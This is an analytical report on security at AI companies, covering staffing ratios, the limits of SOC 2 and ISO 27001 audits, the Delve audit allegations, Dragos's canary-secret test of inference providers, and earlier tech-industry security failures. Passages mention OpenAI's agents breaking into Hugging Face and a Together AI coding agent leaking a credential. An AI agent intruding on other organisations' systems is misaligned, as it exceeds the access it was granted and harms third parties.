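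Job advertisements give a little evidence about the size of the security staff. The Stack found openings at Anthropic in incident response, cloud security and other areas. *Team Pillars*, apparently Anthropic's own guide for job candidates, describes nine security specialisms, including identities and secrets, and hardware. That is a proper security department, whereas in 2022 two part-timers had to cover everything. But advertisements don't show how many people a company employs, and a long list of vacancies could mean that a team is growing fast or that it can't fill its posts.

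### OpenAI and xAI

Pasricha reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February. The company doesn't appear to have published a count of its security staff for any year. Matt Knight already ran its security team when it appointed Dane Stuckey, formerly of Palantir, as chief information security officer in October 2024. Outsiders also can't calculate how many people were in the quarter of production engineers that Sottiaux moved, because they don't know how many production engineers OpenAI has.

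Former staff's accounts of priorities are more informative. According to AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

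OpenAI replies that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. It also says that its most sensitive work sits in separate, tightly restricted code stores, and that the shared store doesn't contain its model weights. Both accounts could be accurate, because the complaints cover several years and the company has since restricted access to some of this material. But if the complaints are right about the earlier period, a larger security team wouldn't have fixed the problem on its own. Deciding who may see which code means slowing down other departments, and only senior management can insist on that.

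In October 2026, US federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. OpenAI says it found the device itself, which counts in its security team's favour.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, doesn't appear to have published a security headcount. It had security staff by spring 2025, when GitGuardian wrote to them about the leaked key. Their reply is better evidence about the team's procedures than its size.

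### Startups, where one person changes the ratio

Fireworks hasn't said how many of its 304 employees work on security, or when it hired the first. A wide guess of 1 to 10 per 100 gives between 3 and 30 people. With a valuation of $17.5 billion:

with 30 security staff: $17.5 billion ÷ 30 = about $0.6 billion each

with 3 security staff: $17.5 billion ÷ 3 = about $5.8 billion each

The range is too wide to say whether Fireworks was better or worse staffed than Anthropic. The number of customers is a better yardstick than valuation. Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers, some with keys stored on its systems, so a security team of 30 would have had over 300 customers per person, and a team of three over 3,000. Fireworks failed to warn each affected customer within hours, and a team of three could not have done so without automation built beforehand.

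The ratio of security staff to headcount is not very informative at smaller firms. Base44, the AI app builder in which Wiz found a missing access check, had eight employees when the website company Wix bought it for about $80 million in June 2025. One full-time security specialist among the eight would have given it 12.5 per 100 employees, a higher ratio than at most large companies. After the sale, Base44 could also draw on Wix's security team, which a count of Base44's own staff would leave out. Wix fixed the fault within a day of hearing about it.

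Lovable, a similar company, had 45 employees when investors valued it at $1.8 billion in July 2025. One security specialist there would have meant a respectable 2.2 security staff per 100 employees, but also $1.8 billion of value per security employee. The two measures lead to different conclusions because small AI companies can now serve millions of users with very few people. One person can't be on call every night, and attackers don't try less hard because a company is small.

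The date of each company's first security hire would show whether it hired for security before or after it had customers. Neither Base44 nor Lovable seems to have announced its first security hire.

### How other companies are staffed

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, is a demanding comparison because criminals have always had an obvious reason to attack it. Its chief executive wrote in 2019 that more than 3,000 employees worked on cybersecurity in some way, at a cost of nearly $600 million a year. The bank had about 256,000 employees, so about 1.2 in every 100 worked on security. Its market value was around $320 billion at the end of 2018, or a little over $100 million per security employee.

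Anthropic's 8% in 2024 was therefore nearly seven times the bank's share. Much of the gap exists because JPMorgan employs tens of thousands of people in branches and call centres, while an AI lab consists largely of engineers and researchers. It would be fairer to compare security staff with developers, a ratio tracked by the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of how companies secure the software they write. Its editions from the 2010s reported averages between one and two software security specialists per 100 developers. But BSIMM's figure excludes people who watch for intruders or manage office computers, and Anthropic's percentage probably includes them. To allow a comparison, Anthropic would have to publish the size of its application security team separately.

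A company can report a much higher ratio of security staff to employees if it counts effort instead of job titles. In September 2024, Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its Secure Future Initiative. That was about 15 per 100 of its 228,000 employees, well above anything Anthropic has reported. Most of those engineers presumably had other jobs before and went back to them afterwards.

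In their 2025 survey of several hundred security chiefs, IANS Research and the recruiter Artico Search found that security teams elsewhere had grown by 7% on average, the slowest rate in four years. Only 11% of the chiefs thought they had enough staff, so matching the average wouldn't prove that a company is adequately protected. An AI lab also can't grow its team several times over without hiring people away from companies that are already short of them.

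On the available evidence, Anthropic did not have unusually few security staff, at least in 2024, contrary to the prediction for fast-growing AI companies. The prediction may well hold for application startups, but nobody has the numbers for them. At Anthropic, growth is more likely to affect how new the security staff are, and how much code and how many customers each of them has to cover.

### Whether more staff means fewer breaches

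Researchers have rarely tested this directly, because companies seldom disclose how many security staff they have, so they have studied who is in charge instead. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that firms with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have a reported breach. This fits Kamiya and colleagues' result for risk committees, and the same caution applies, since such firms probably differ from their peers in other ways. The finding is also about IT executives rather than security chiefs, whose role is different.

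*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) seems to show the opposite, since firms whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach. Recently formed committees accounted for this pattern, which faded as the committees became established. A new committee might improve detection or disclosure, or security trouble might lead a firm to set one up.

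Reverse causation can make a useful hire look harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, none with a security chief. Half are easy targets with a 20% chance of a breach each year, and half are hard targets with a 5% chance. In the first year 100 easy targets and 25 hard targets suffer a breach, and all 125 hire a chief, who cuts the risk by a quarter. The expected rates in the second year are:

firms with a chief: (100 × 15% + 25 × 3.75%) ÷ 125 = 12.8%

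firms without one: (400 × 20% + 475 × 5%) ÷ 875 = 11.9%

In this invented example, every security chief made their firm safer, but firms with a chief still have more breaches than firms without one because most of them were easy targets to begin with. To find the benefit, a study would have to compare each firm with its own earlier record, or with similar firms that had not yet hired one.

Some companies have stepped up security after an incident. Microsoft launched its initiative in November 2023, months after Chinese hackers got into US officials' email through its systems. OpenAI moved its production engineers in August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's hardening drive in April 2026 came right after its two publishing mistakes, though its new model's hacking ability may have been the stronger reason. A comparison of the labs' security effort in September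 2026 with their incidents over the previous year would therefore show the two rising together, and readers could wrongly conclude that security work causes breaches.

Timing also seems to affect how well security spending works. *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one, and that the benefit was larger when the investment was voluntary. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) found that owning more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches at US hospitals. The benefit depended on how deeply a hospital had built the technology into its daily work. Hospitals differ greatly from AI labs, but a lab could also hire 300 security engineers and let its product teams ignore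 them.

Better data on the labs would include yearly counts of security staff, split by function, from before any incident. US rules don't require listed companies to disclose these counts. Anthropic's first annual report will have to describe how it manages cybersecurity risk and what expertise the responsible managers have, but it can leave out how many people work for them.

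## Security certificates compared with actual practice

AI companies rarely publish the size of their security teams, so customers look at certificates instead. Business customers most often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. An outside auditor checks the company for both, but the company decides much of what the auditor looks at.

### How an accountant produces a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2. The company first decides which of its systems the report will cover, then which categories of criteria to include. Security is compulsory, but the company can leave out the other four: availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly). The criteria are broad. For example, one essentially requires that people get only the access they need for their jobs.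 The company writes its own controls to meet the criteria, such as "managers review administrator accounts every quarter".

A licensed accountant then examines these controls. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, because a company could pass Type 1 with an alerting system that its staff switch off the next day.

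The finished report opens with the accountant's opinion. It also includes the company's description of its systems and a signed statement that the description is accurate. The longest part of a Type 2 report lists each control, how the accountant tested it and the result. The accountant lists each failure as an exception. The opinion can still be favourable if other controls cover the gap, so a customer who learns only that a supplier "has SOC 2" doesn't know how many controls failed. Companies usually show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

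Accountants test many controls by sampling. Suppose a company is late in cancelling the accounts of 5% of departing employees, and the accountant checks 25 departures. The chance that the sample contains no late cancellation is:

0.95^25 ≈ 28%

If the company is late in only 2% of cases, the chance rises to 60%. Sampling is a sensible way to find frequent lapses, but it can miss rare ones, and an intruder may need only one forgotten account.

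### How ISO 27001 differs

ISO 27001 mainly covers how a company manages security. The company has to identify its risks, decide how to deal with each one, put people in charge and review the results. It compares its measures with a list of 93 controls and can leave out any control if it can justify doing so. An auditor from a certification body first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year between full audits.

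A customer of a company with ISO 27001 certification typically gets a one-page certificate that names the scope but includes no test results. ISO 27001 is therefore better evidence that a company has an orderly process, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report is better evidence about whether particular controls worked. Under either standard, a company can limit the scope to the product it sells and leave out the machines its researchers use. The customer would have to notice the omission from a line or two of description.

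### What an audit of Fireworks might have caught

A SOC 2 audit should find some of the failures in the chain of breaches that began at Fireworks, but it would almost certainly miss others.

| Failure | Would a Type 2 audit have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Internal credentials at Fireworks opened several customers' secrets | Quite possibly, since access rights are central to the security criteria |
| Development machines had a route to customer data | Only if Fireworks had included those machines in the scope |
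| The cloud provider behind those machines had its own security incident | Probably not, since companies usually exclude their suppliers' controls |
| Fireworks took three days to warn Uber | Not if its control allowed 72 hours |
| Uber's alerts ignored misuse of valid credentials | Not in a report on Fireworks, because the alerts were Uber's |
| Cursor's agent traces contained passwords | Only if Cursor had a control that required someone to look for them |

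The delay in warning Uber illustrates a general weakness of security certificates. The accountant compares what a company did with what it said it would do. If Fireworks had promised to warn customers within three days, it would have roughly kept that promise while an intruder copied driving licences. An accountant might question a weak promise, but the criteria don't set a deadline in hours.

Excluding suppliers from a SOC 2 report is normal and not necessarily deceptive. The excluded supplier often has its own report, which the company is supposed to read. That report also lists controls that the supplier's customers must operate themselves, such as restricting the keys they hand over. A customer that files the report without reading that list may think the supplier handles all the controls.

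The reports also cover only a past period. If a company's Type 2 period ended in June 2026, an accountant would not test the controls it used that October until the next audit, and customers might not see the results until well into 2027. Companies fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no accountant has tested that claim.

### Certificates at companies that had incidents

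Many of the companies in the breach record had security certificates. The table relies mostly on the companies' own public statements, which seldom give a certificate's scope and never list the exceptions.

| Company and incident | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | How well the dates match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox.ai, default password (June 2025) | Type 2 | Yes | Passed both audits in 2019, when the test account was last in use |
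| OpenAI, through Mixpanel (November 2025) | Type 2 | Yes | Advertised for business products in 2025 |
| Anthropic, publishing mistakes (March 2026) | Type 2 | Yes | Advertised before the incidents |
| LiteLLM, poisoned package (March 2026) | Yes | Yes | On its website when the compromise became public |
| Vercel, through Context.ai (April 2026) | Type 2 | Yes | Advertised before the incident |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents (July 2026) | Type 2 | Not established | Advertised before the incident |
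| Fireworks (October 2026) | Type 2 | Not established | Announced in 2024; current status not established |
| Cursor, through Fireworks (October 2026) | Type 2 | Not established | Advertised in 2025 |
| Notion, through Fireworks (October 2026) | Type 2 | Yes | Advertised for several years before |

Paradox.ai is the most awkward case for the auditors because the failure was as basic as an account with the password 123456. Brian Krebs, who reported on the company in July 2025, asked how it had passed two audits with such practices. Paradox.ai replied that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to its internal standards. It also admitted that its annual penetration tests had missed the account.

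At Anthropic, by contrast, the open folder of drafts was in a publishing system that audits of the company's products probably didn't cover, so those audits may have been sound and unrelated to the mistake.

The table can't show that certificates are useless, because nearly every company that sells software to large businesses has one. Suppose 90% of such companies have a certificate, and that having one halves the risk of a breach. The share of breached companies with a certificate would then be:

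(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 82%

Almost every AI company that sells to large businesses has to get a security certificate, so more than four in five breached companies would have one even if certificates worked very well. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare breach rates at similar companies with and without certificates, but few similar companies lack one.

### Delve and the 494 draft reports

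All of this assumes that the auditor really did the tests. In 2026 that assumption came into question for hundreds of startups at once.

Delve, founded in 2023, sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar audits in days instead of months. It went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator in 2024 and raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, an email went out to several hundred of its clients, warning that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports and claiming that the reports were fraudulent.

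The fullest account of the accusations is *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), whose anonymous author worked at one of those clients and compared notes with people at others. It describes a product in which clients clicked "accept" on ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The public page advertising the company's security was already filled in on the first day, before anyone had done any work. When the author's company forgot to enrol some employees, Delve allegedly marked their training and background checks as complete anyway.

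Outsiders cannot easily check those claims, but they can check the leaked files, because deepdelver published them. Of the 575 files, 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 drafts, including 259 for Type 2. The same sentence about antivirus scanning appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 drafts, and an ungrammatical sentence about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492.

Companies are supposed to write the descriptions of their own systems, and plenty of honest ones start from a template, so identical wording there isn't strong evidence of wrongdoing. Identical wording in the tests and conclusions is much more troubling, because only the auditor should write those. According to deepdelver, some drafts contained the auditor's test results and verdict before the client had supplied a signature, a description of the company or a network diagram.

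All 259 Type 2 drafts also contained a statement that the accountant couldn't test how the client communicated changes in key staff, because no significant changes had occurred. The period covered was typically three months. If each client had a 99% chance of no such change, the chance that all 259 had none would be about 7% (0.99^259). At 95%, it would be less than two in a million. Even 95% seems too high, because the clients were mostly young startups, where people change jobs often. Every draft also contained a sentence reporting that the client had no security incidents, with the same word missing each time.

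Delve denied the accusations from the start. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the email contained "falsified claims" and that their reports remained valid, deepdelver reports. Kaushik confirmed that human error had made public a document that linked to draft reports. After deepdelver's article appeared in March 2026, Delve said that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the final reports. It attributed the similarities to templates, which other compliance platforms also provide.

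The template explanation accounts for part of the evidence. Auditors do reuse test procedures, and a draft might contain "no exceptions noted" as a placeholder for the auditor to overwrite. This is risky because a busy auditor may leave the placeholder in, but it wouldn't prove that nobody did the tests. The best check would be to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers. If auditors had changed the results for some clients, the template explanation would be much more plausible. deepdelver alleges that the auditors signed the template nearly unchanged, and that over 99% of recent clients went through the same two audit firms.

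The accusers aren't neutral either. deepdelver admits that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet while the false answers helped it win customers. That gives the company a strong reason to blame its supplier. But the admission is embarrassing, which makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable. The text comparison doesn't depend on the author's honesty as long as the files are genuine. Kaushik's confirmation that draft reports had leaked is evidence that they are, though it doesn't authenticate every file.

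Delve exposed links to clients' draft reports, and the published drafts are nearly identical, down to the test results. The claims that Delve fabricated evidence and that auditors signed reports without testing anything remain allegations unless a court, a state accountancy board or the AICPA confirms them. Y Combinator and Delve parted ways in April 2026. The split shows how much the affair had damaged Delve's reputation, but it doesn't confirm the allegations, because an accelerator can drop a company just to avoid bad publicity.

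Two of Delve's clients also appear in the breach record. deepdelver names Lovable, a client whose permissions change reopened access to other users' chats. In the week attackers poisoned LiteLLM's software, TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. LiteLLM then hired Vanta, a Delve competitor, to help it recertify for both standards. It has since announced a new Type 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

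A genuine audit might not have prevented the breach at LiteLLM. The attackers got in through a security scanner, and an accountant might well have counted the use of that scanner in the company's favor, along with the usual check that someone reviews changes to the code.

### Two million marked prompts

Researchers can also test a company's promises without its cooperation. The best example so far is the experiment with fake secrets that HD Moore's team ran between July and November 2026. The experiment is more informative than the number of breaches it found. Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

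KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could tie any use of a planted key to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting. Many prompts also contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Dragos used these fetches and some deliberately faulty requests to trace about 2,000 routes that prompts took between companies. Several hundred of those routes passed through a system it couldn't identify.

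The largest of the three breaches happened in late October. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short windows, and the thief got every one. Some of those requests had failed before any model ran, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived, though no provider has confirmed this. If Dragos is right, turning off storage could not have helped, because the thief had the prompt before the provider could store or delete it.

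The thief was far more likely to be an outside criminal than an employee. Within hours in some cases, the thief was testing keys, searching the accounts for more secrets and trying to create new users. Keys sent to two different providers also turned up on the same rented server, though one person could conceivably have worked at both companies.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts had been sent with a request for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace where anyone can resell access to models, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, entered stolen passwords by hand. Another company was quietly forwarding some of its customers' prompts to that marketplace, and told Dragos it had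 stopped.

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same thing happened with prompts sent through American hosts that resold the lab's models, so a customer's prompts could have reached the lab even if the customer chose an American provider to avoid it.

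Dragos hasn't published how many providers it tested, so the test gives no breach rate. The count of three is also a minimum, because the test can't detect a thief who reads prompts for business secrets but ignores the keys, or one who recognises the bait.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to a pool of inference providers. Three days after Moore's post, it removed three providers and took 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model) off its zero-data-retention list (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). The researchers had flagged only some of the 125, and OpenRouter dropped the others as a precaution (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). The total is therefore not a count of endpoints that broke a promise not to retain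 data.

OpenRouter notified the customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the Dragos method to run such tests continuously and will require validation before it restores an endpoint to the list, which raises the question of what validation it required before. Neither company has named its three providers, and KBY Technologies points out that they may not be the same three.

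Together AI, a large American inference provider, published the most specific reply, *Security event* (2026), which concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent put a credential into a public code repository while working on the company's software. The credential gave access to a private store of prompt samples that staff had collected for testing. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys. Unlike the ten startup and supplier incidents, this is a documented case of an AI tool leaking a key that led to a breach.

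*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice of 24 November in which MiniMax, a Chinese lab, blamed its own security monitoring. The monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked for zero data retention. It stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it recorded only links and network addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had gone to third parties. It has deleted the stored links and disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

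This explanation is plausible, since opening links automatically is a common way to look for malware. If it is correct, the security control broke a privacy promise by working as intended. An accountant checking these systems would have found the monitoring running and might have found nothing stored in the main prompt database.

If MiniMax is the lab that Dragos declined to name, its account also has to explain an incident reported by The Hacker News. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But a log containing the full link would also explain the post, and staff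 looking into Dragos's complaint would have had good reason to search one. MiniMax has since deleted the links, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

Two other providers, Novita and Phala, also posted notices. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. That advice is more useful than an assurance that nobody found evidence of harm. Some affected providers had published nothing when OpenRouter made its announcement, so their customers had to rely on OpenRouter to tell them.

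### Whether certified organisations are safer

The least encouraging evidence on certification comes from an earlier generation of websites. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* used automated tests for things like spam and unwanted software to compare sites that displayed a TRUSTe privacy seal with about half a million other sites. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of themselves. Dubious sites were especially keen to get a seal with such lax requirements because they had trouble earning trust in other ways.

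Sites with a stricter seal, from BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so Edelman's result applies mainly to certificates that are easy to get. SOC 2 is probably harder to get than TRUSTe's seal was. The mechanism also depends on companies being able to choose whether to get certified. When every large customer demands SOC 2, careful and careless companies both get it, and customers can infer little about a company's security from the certificate.

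Companies can still choose their auditor, and a careless company has an incentive to pick the quickest. deepdelver describes Delve cutting its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when a client threatened to go to a competitor, and adding ISO 27001 and a penetration test for free. deepdelver also found that quite a few large customers never opened the finished report. If customers only check that a report exists, paying for a thorough auditor is a waste of money. Customers can weaken this incentive by asking which firm did the audit and reading the exceptions listed in the report.

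The hospital study by Angst and colleagues (2017) helps explain how a real control can achieve so little. They matched data on more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups, which they interpreted as "symbolic" adopters, who adopt a practice mainly to look respectable, and "substantive" adopters, who change how they work. Security technology did less to prevent breaches at the symbolic adopters, which tended to be smaller, for-profit and unaffiliated with a university. Even at the substantive adopters, the benefit took time to appear.

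The researchers inferred the hospitals' motives from characteristics such as these and from their patterns of breaches, without observing how staff behaved. Some of the hospitals labeled "symbolic" may therefore have been short of money. But an AI startup that gets its first certificate in a few weeks because a customer insists on it closely resembles a symbolic adopter. The delay before any benefit appears is also a problem for a company whose systems change every month.

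Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme provides the best evidence for certificates. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts and defences against malware. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers, while Cyber Essentials Plus also requires the assessor to test the company's computers. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

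Organisations that volunteer for the scheme are probably more careful to begin with. If that alone explained the figure, they would make only one claim for every 12.5 made by comparable organisations even without the certificate (1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5). Carefulness seems unlikely to make that much difference, so the controls probably help. But part of the gap could come from differences in insurance, because many small British companies get a policy free with the certificate and may not remember to claim on insurance they never looked for.

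St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the small advice firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. This avoids much of the selection problem because the requirement included firms that would never have volunteered. However, the figure is the company's own before-and-after comparison, with no control group, and other security measures may have changed at the same time. The scheme also differs from SOC 2 in ways that could matter, since every firm has to meet the same short list of requirements and an assessor tests them on real machines.

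Those five protections would have done little to protect the passwords in Cursor's traces or the keys Fireworks held for its customers. An equivalent for AI suppliers would need its own short list, perhaps starting with keys that expire quickly and work only from approved networks. An assessor could then plant marked secrets in a supplier's prompts and stored data, as Dragos did, and see whether anyone used them.

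## How earlier technology booms compare

A common claim is that AI companies are repeating an old pattern, in which a technology firm grows fast, neglects security, suffers a public embarrassment and then reforms. Five earlier cases can test it: Microsoft in 2002, Twitter from 2009, Uber from 2014, Bitcoin exchanges in their first years, and Zoom in 2020. The relevant questions are how fast each firm or sector grew, what failed, what forced a change and whether the change lasted.

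### Microsoft and Zoom stopped work on new features

Microsoft fits the pattern imperfectly. It grew enormously in the 1990s, but by 2001 its revenue was rising only about 10% a year. Its security failure was also different, because the 2001 worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft software on customers' machines rather than through the company's own databases. In *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, Microsoft says Bill Gates wrote to every employee on 15 January 2002 because of those attacks and the earlier "I Love You" virus.

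The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed Bill Gates's memo in full. Gates told programmers that when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should fix the problem. His reason was largely commercial, since customers who distrusted the software wouldn't adopt the new products he was planning. Microsoft set aside February 2002 to train 7,000 programmers in security, according to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*.

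Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year, so sceptics had good reason to wait for results. Cherry gave it better prospects than the others because it came from the top of the company. Microsoft then changed how it wrote software. Its *Trustworthy Computing at 10* describes the most visible result, the Security Development Lifecycle, which was meant to catch problems during development instead of after release. By the initiative's tenth anniversary, experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become much harder to break into, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*.

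In 2023, Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's hosted email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A US government review board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the board also found Microsoft had given security investment and risk management too low a priority.

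Both verdicts on Microsoft could be right, because twenty years of outside testing may have improved Windows without doing much for the company's email service. Windows runs on customers' machines, where any researcher can take it apart and publish the flaws. Nobody outside Microsoft can inspect the email service that way.

Zoom grew much more suddenly. Its daily count of meeting participants rose thirtyfold in four months, from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes these figures as users, but a person who joined three meetings in a day counts three times.

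Zoom's security failures began before the surge. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from reading a conversation, while keeping keys that could have given it access to meetings. In 2018 Zoom also secretly installed software on Macs that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser. Law360's *FTC, Zoom Reach Deal To Settle Claims Over Security Failings* (2020) reports that the FTC had been investigating for more than a year by the time of the settlement in November 2020, so the investigation started before the pandemic. Zoom's growth can't have caused decisions that it made years earlier, though it did mean that far more people cared about them.

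On 1 April 2020 Zoom stopped feature work for 90 days and moved its engineers to security and privacy. That month it acknowledged that its service generally couldn't provide end-to-end encryption (Alston & Bird, 2020). It introduced end-to-end encryption in October and has kept it, but missed its own deadline for a report on government requests for data. Zoom's settlement with the FTC required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years but imposed no fine, according to *Zoom settles FTC case accusing it of privacy missteps with no fine* (Morris, 2020). Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

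### Twitter and Uber failed in the same way twice

In the year to February 2009, Twitter's monthly visitors in the United States rose from about half a million to 7 million. Intruders gained administrative control of the site twice in the first five months of 2009. According to LinuxSecurity's *Twitter Settles FTC Charges That It Failed to Protect User Data*, in the first breach intruders used an automatic tool to guess a password, which was a common dictionary word, and sent fake tweets from accounts including Barack Obama's. In the second, they got into an employee's personal email and worked out an administrative password from information there. The FTC's final order in 2011 barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about security and required an independent audit every other year for 10 years.

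In July 2020, while the order was in force, hackers phoned Twitter employees, tricked some of them into revealing their login details, and used internal tools to take over famous people's accounts, again including Barack Obama's. Twitter then hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, to run security, and dismissed him in January 2022.

Zatko became a whistleblower that year and testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Data Security at Risk* (2022). He alleged that far too many of Twitter's staff could access live systems and user data, and that experienced colleagues had told him the company had never complied with the 2011 order, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. Twitter replied that outside audits filed with the FTC showed its compliance and that Zatko had taken no part in them (KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*). IAPP noted that Twitter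 also called his testimony inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Fortune (2022) cautioned that much of his case rested on second-hand knowledge and opinion.

The 2020 hack is better evidence than Zatko's testimony that the reform hadn't lasted, because nobody disputes that the hack happened. Twitter's audits don't settle the question, because an auditor can confirm that a company has the programme an order requires while thousands of employees keep access they don't need, much as a SOC 2 auditor can approve a weak promise. Fox Business' *Twitter ‘over a decade behind’ industry standards for cybersecurity* reports that Zatko complained the FTC was left "letting companies grade their own homework".

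Uber's bookings grew roughly sevenfold between 2014 and 2016, and it had a breach in both years. In 2014 one of its engineers posted a key on GitHub that gave full administrator rights over the company's cloud storage, and an intruder used it to take data about more than 100,000 people. In 2016 intruders found another key in a private GitHub repository. According to the FTC, they got in with engineers' passwords that had leaked from other companies. Uber neither banned its engineers from reusing passwords nor required a second login step. The intruders took 25.6 million names and email addresses and 607,000 driving licence numbers in the United States alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Hit with New FTC Breach Settlement* puts the worldwide total at 57 million riders and drivers.

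Uber paid the intruders $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers and told the public about the breach 372 days after learning of it. Throughout that time, the FTC was dealing with the company over an earlier breach. The agency replaced its original settlement with a stricter one, under which Uber could face penalties if it hid certain incidents again (FTC). In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstruction. The same year, an intruder got into Uber's internal systems with a contractor's stolen password by sending login prompts until the contractor approved one.

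By the time of the Fireworks breach in October 2026, Uber had become better at limiting what its keys could open and much better at reporting a theft. The stolen credentials opened only one supplier's storage, whereas the 2014 key opened everything. Uber still didn't notice the theft on its own, but it notified the states about a month after Fireworks warned it.

### Bitcoin exchanges and the statistics

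Bitcoin exchanges swap ordinary money for bitcoins and usually hold the coins for their customers. They are the most useful of the five cases because researchers studied a whole group, including exchanges where nothing went wrong. In *Beware the Middleman* (2013), Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin followed 40 exchanges until January 2013. By then, 18 had closed. Nine of the 40 had suffered a breach, and five of those nine had closed.

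The researchers estimated how the chance of a breach varied with an exchange's trading volume and age:

log-odds of a breach = −4.304 + 0.514 × log₂(bitcoins traded per day) − 0.104 × months in operation

For a one-year-old exchange trading 275 bitcoins a day, the log-odds of having had a breach are −1.39, which is a 20% chance. At 5,570 bitcoins a day, the chance is 70%. Each doubling of volume multiplies the odds by about 1.7, but with only nine breaches in the data, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.9.

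Exchanges were also about 16% less likely to close for each doubling of volume. Customers therefore had to choose between a busy exchange that thieves were more likely to rob and a quieter one that was more likely to close.

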